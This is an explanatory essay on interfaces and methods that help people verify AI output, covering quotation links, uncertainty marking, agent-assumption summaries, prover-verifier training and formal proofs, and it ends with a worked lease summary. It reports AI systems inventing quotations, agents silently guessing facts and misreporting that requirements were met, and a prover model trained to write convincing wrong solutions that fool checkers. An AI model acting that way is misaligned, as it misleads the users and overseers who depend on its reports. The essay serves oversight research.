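The program flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red. The researchers examined these and found that 79 were wrong and five were false alarms. Of the 79, the AI had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not examine the green quotations in the same way, so this doesn't show how many bad quotations the program missed.

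Twenty-six creative professionals used the tool with and without the coloured links. With the links, they hovered over citations an average of 21 times instead of three, and rated their trust in the AI at 5.1 out of 7 instead of 4.6. But 95% of those hovers were over the new underlines, which gave people more to point at. They opened an average of only 2.6 documents with the links, compared with 1.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

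Participants paid more attention to suspicious quotations, hovering over each red underline about four times as often as each green one. The experiment didn't measure whether they caught more errors in their own scripts, so the increase in trust is hard to interpret. The increase was justified if people trusted the green quotations more and the red ones less, but not if they trusted everything more.

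A green underline shows only that the words appear in the document. The document may be out of date, or the next sentence may change the meaning of those words. One participant described answers about hydrogen as misleading and factually incorrect even though the AI had drawn on the collection. Linked quotations are more useful for a lease, because the tenant needs to know the lease's exact wording.

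### Source passages or an AI's explanation

When the AI paraphrases a source instead of quoting it, a designer can show the reader relevant passages or have an AI explain why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested both methods by giving 162 people AI answers to questions about three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, another saw an AI's explanation, and a third, for comparison, could open the full article.

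The groups judged similar shares of answers correctly: 86% with the article, 83% with the passages and 81% with the explanation. The researchers also report how often each group accepted answers. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply the following rates:

| | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
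| Three passages | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The three groups were about equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AI explanation mainly made people much more willing to accept an answer, so they missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The better design depends on how common and how serious errors are. If these rates held for 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, people would miss about four errors with the passages and 12 with the explanation. But they would reject about 156 right answers with the passages and 19 with the explanation.

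The experiment was a hard test of AI explanations because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answers, but had instructed that AI to justify them. It still flagged some wrong answers. An AI instructed to look for mistakes might have helped people catch more of them.

The program chose the passages partly by the words in the AI's answer, so it could miss a paragraph that contradicted the answer in different words. For short answers such as a location, the kind of help people got made no reliable difference to their accuracy. For lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with the AI explanation, and perhaps better than with the passages. Three paragraphs may be enough to check the rent in a lease, but not a list of all the tenant's duties.

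### Marking the uncertain parts

An AI system can mark the parts of its answer that are most likely to be wrong, so that readers know what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and supporting arguments, each with its own score, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

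| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 83% | 52% |
| Whole answer scored | 77% | 55% |
| Each argument scored | 82% | 52% |
| Uncertain words shaded | 89% | 57% |

None of the markings made people's final answers more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often overall, perhaps because the unshaded words seemed safe. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked on sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the comparison group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people used the diagram in place of sources and web searches, which are stronger checks.

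The marks may have been too inaccurate to help. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and such models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. A score for a single word can also be misleading, because it reflects how likely the model was to choose that word. "Large" may get a low score only because "big" was also likely, even though both words would state the same fact, and the words of a common misconception may get high scores.

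Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound unsure. This barely changed v_bal, and making every answer sound unsure worked at least as well. The earlier simulation in which stated certainty matched a model's internal confidence had more encouraging results, but they also depended on that confidence being a reasonably good guide to accuracy.

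Designers can also make reasoning easier to follow without marking any of it as doubtful. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. People detected 73.5% of errors and took about 65 seconds per problem when the solutions were in ordinary text. They detected 85.6% and took 58 seconds when a diagram connected each number to the calculations that used it. The detection rate was 81% with steps in coloured text and 83% with a layout resembling a computer program.

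These results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that numbered steps made errors in school mathematics harder to judge. But Zhu and colleagues changed only the text and used AI raters, which don't lose their place on a page. Zhou and colleagues also kept the original problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour, which makes a changed number easier for a person to notice. However, their collection contained 450 wrong solutions and only 50 right ones. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence about false alarms, and people may be less alert when most solutions are right.

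*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an interface that marks faulty steps in red and draws lines to the later steps they affect. This could save a reader much of the work of checking if the system marks the right steps.

### Showing what an agent assumed

Long records of an agent's actions are especially hard to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent that uses a web browser how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed the estimate among all the other actions in the record.

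For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, such as searching for trains on a Friday, and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did poorly because they often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's steps looked reasonable, even though an agent can carry out reasonable steps incorrectly.

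In the third study, the researchers put the list of requirements and assumptions next to the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the evidence was missing, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong.

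| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers describe the difference in accuracy as not meaningful. Their averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small improvement came from two fewer false alarms. The new interface helped participants find errors faster, but it also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

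The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate check, such as a program comparing the date in the request with the date on the ticket. The list of assumptions has less of this problem because it shows users choices they can judge for themselves. Participants liked the list, and some had different preferences from those the agent had assumed.

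People may not examine the evidence they are given, even when it is good. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams that link facts) put too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

An AI that checks an agent's work can react differently from a person. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models judged whether a recommended restaurant met a list of requirements, using customer reviews that always contained the evidence needed to spot an error. The models caught more than 99% of the wrong recommendations, with or without an account of how the recommending AI had checked its work. But they rejected more of the right recommendations when they saw a detailed account (60%) than when they saw none (39%). The account seemed to give them more claims to doubt.

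This happened mainly in three of the models, while two versions of Claude Opus changed little. Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant greatly reduced the false alarms in all five. So a user who asks an AI to check an agent's report should label the evidence clearly, and may get better results by leaving out the agent's description of its own thoroughness. The results don't show how people would react to the same accounts.

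### Training models to give checkable reasons

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that others can check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this for school mathematics problems with a method called a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. In one, it wrote correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the other, it wrote wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, and the prover had to make its correct solutions clearer.

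People with limited time also became better at checking the solutions written to be helpful and worse at checking those written to deceive, although only the small model had taken part in the training. The same process can therefore produce clear solutions or convincing errors, depending on what the developers reward. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that training on human approval has a similar risk.

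These models are now old. The method also reduces accuracy compared with training only for correct answers, a loss known as the legibility tax. In 2026, Kim and Lee proposed a modified version of the game to reduce this loss.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Zhu and colleagues followed a small model, Tulu 3.1, through several stages of training. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose greatly, but v_bal changed little. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without seeing the reasoning, seeing it led them to reject the answer 72% of the time before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. Among the seven models they compared, the more accurate ones tended to have lower v_bal. This fits the idea that better models make errors that are harder to spot, although the raters were again AI models.

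### Proofs that a computer can check

For some software, an AI can provide a formal proof, which sets out every logical step in a form that a program called a proof checker can test. The user doesn't need to trust the AI or follow its reasoning, because the checker rejects a proof with an invalid step. This fits well with Fok and Weld's comparison to problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, since the AI does the slow work of finding the proof and the checker only has to test it.

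Writing such proofs by hand can take years of expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. An AI that could write them quickly would make this kind of check practical for much more software.

The user still has to check that the AI has proved the right statement. The faulty postage program, for example, makes postage free on orders over $50 when it should do so on orders of $50 or more. An AI could give a valid proof that the program never charges a negative amount, but this would not expose the mistake. No valid proof could exist for the statement "postage is free on every order of $50 or more". But if the AI misread the instructions and wrote "over $50" in the statement as well, the proof would succeed.

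When an AI supplies a proof about code, people can check the statement it proved instead of the code itself. They usually have much less to read, but the statement can still be hard to judge. Assertions are also short statements about what code should do, and programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment missed about half of the incorrect ones.

The conditions in a statement matter too. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as its inputs don't exceed a set size. Someone who read only "formally verified" might think the proof covered larger inputs, or that it showed the program's results were correct.

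### A contract summary, before and after

Several of these designs could make a lease summary easier to check, even though the summary can't come with a proof that it is fair. The table shows parts of the tenant's summary before and after a redesign. The lease details are invented.

| Original summary | Redesigned summary | Error that the change exposes |
|---|---|---|
| You may leave after three years. | Clause 14: "on six months' written notice, if no rent is owed". A link opens the full clause. | The original left out two conditions. |
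| You will pay $30,000 a year. | Rent of $30,000 (clause 3) + service charge of $4,500 (clause 5) = $34,500 a year. | The original left out a payment. |
| You must repair the shop. | Assumes that the repairs cover only the inside of the shop. Clause 1 defines "the premises". | The AI assumed the wrong meaning of a term. |
| The landlord insures the windows. | Not found. Searched for "window", "glass" and "insurance". | The original presented a guess as a term of the lease. |
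| No mention of the roof. | A list of all 31 clauses, with clause 22, "Roof", marked "not summarised". | The original left out a clause. |

A program should compare each quotation with the lease and highlight any that don't match. This would catch invented wording but not a quotation that stops too early, so the link should open the whole clause. In the redesigned line about leaving, the tenant can see the notice period without looking anything up and read the rest of clause 14 in about a minute.

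Showing the payments separately lets the tenant check the addition and notice a missing payment. After reading the assumption about repairs, the tenant can check the definition in clause 1, where they may find that "the premises" includes the outside walls. The AI should state only the assumptions that could change what the tenant owes or is allowed to do, because a long list would be as tiring to read as an agent's full record.

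"Not found" is more useful than a guess, but its reliability depends on the search. If the lease refers to "glazing", the AI's three search words could miss the clause. If the AI lists those words, the tenant can see what it didn't search for and try another word.

The list of clauses helps the reader find omissions, the errors they are least likely to notice in an ordinary summary. A program should copy the numbers and headings from the lease, since an AI that overlooked clause 22 in the summary might also leave it out of the list. The tenant can then look through the headings and read any clause that might cost them money. The headings won't reveal a duty to pay for the roof if it is in a clause headed "General", so the AI should also mark every clause that mentions a payment by the tenant.

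The redesigned summary should leave out an overall confidence score and any paragraph arguing that the summary is accurate. Neither would show the tenant where an error is, and the paragraph might make the tenant more likely to accept one.

If the tenant spends a minute on each of the five lines and five minutes on the clause list, the check takes ten minutes. Reading all forty pages at three minutes a page would take two hours. The shorter check can't settle some questions, such as whether a duty to repair the roof includes replacing it. The tenant would need a solicitor for that, but could ask about clause 22 instead of paying for a review of the whole lease.
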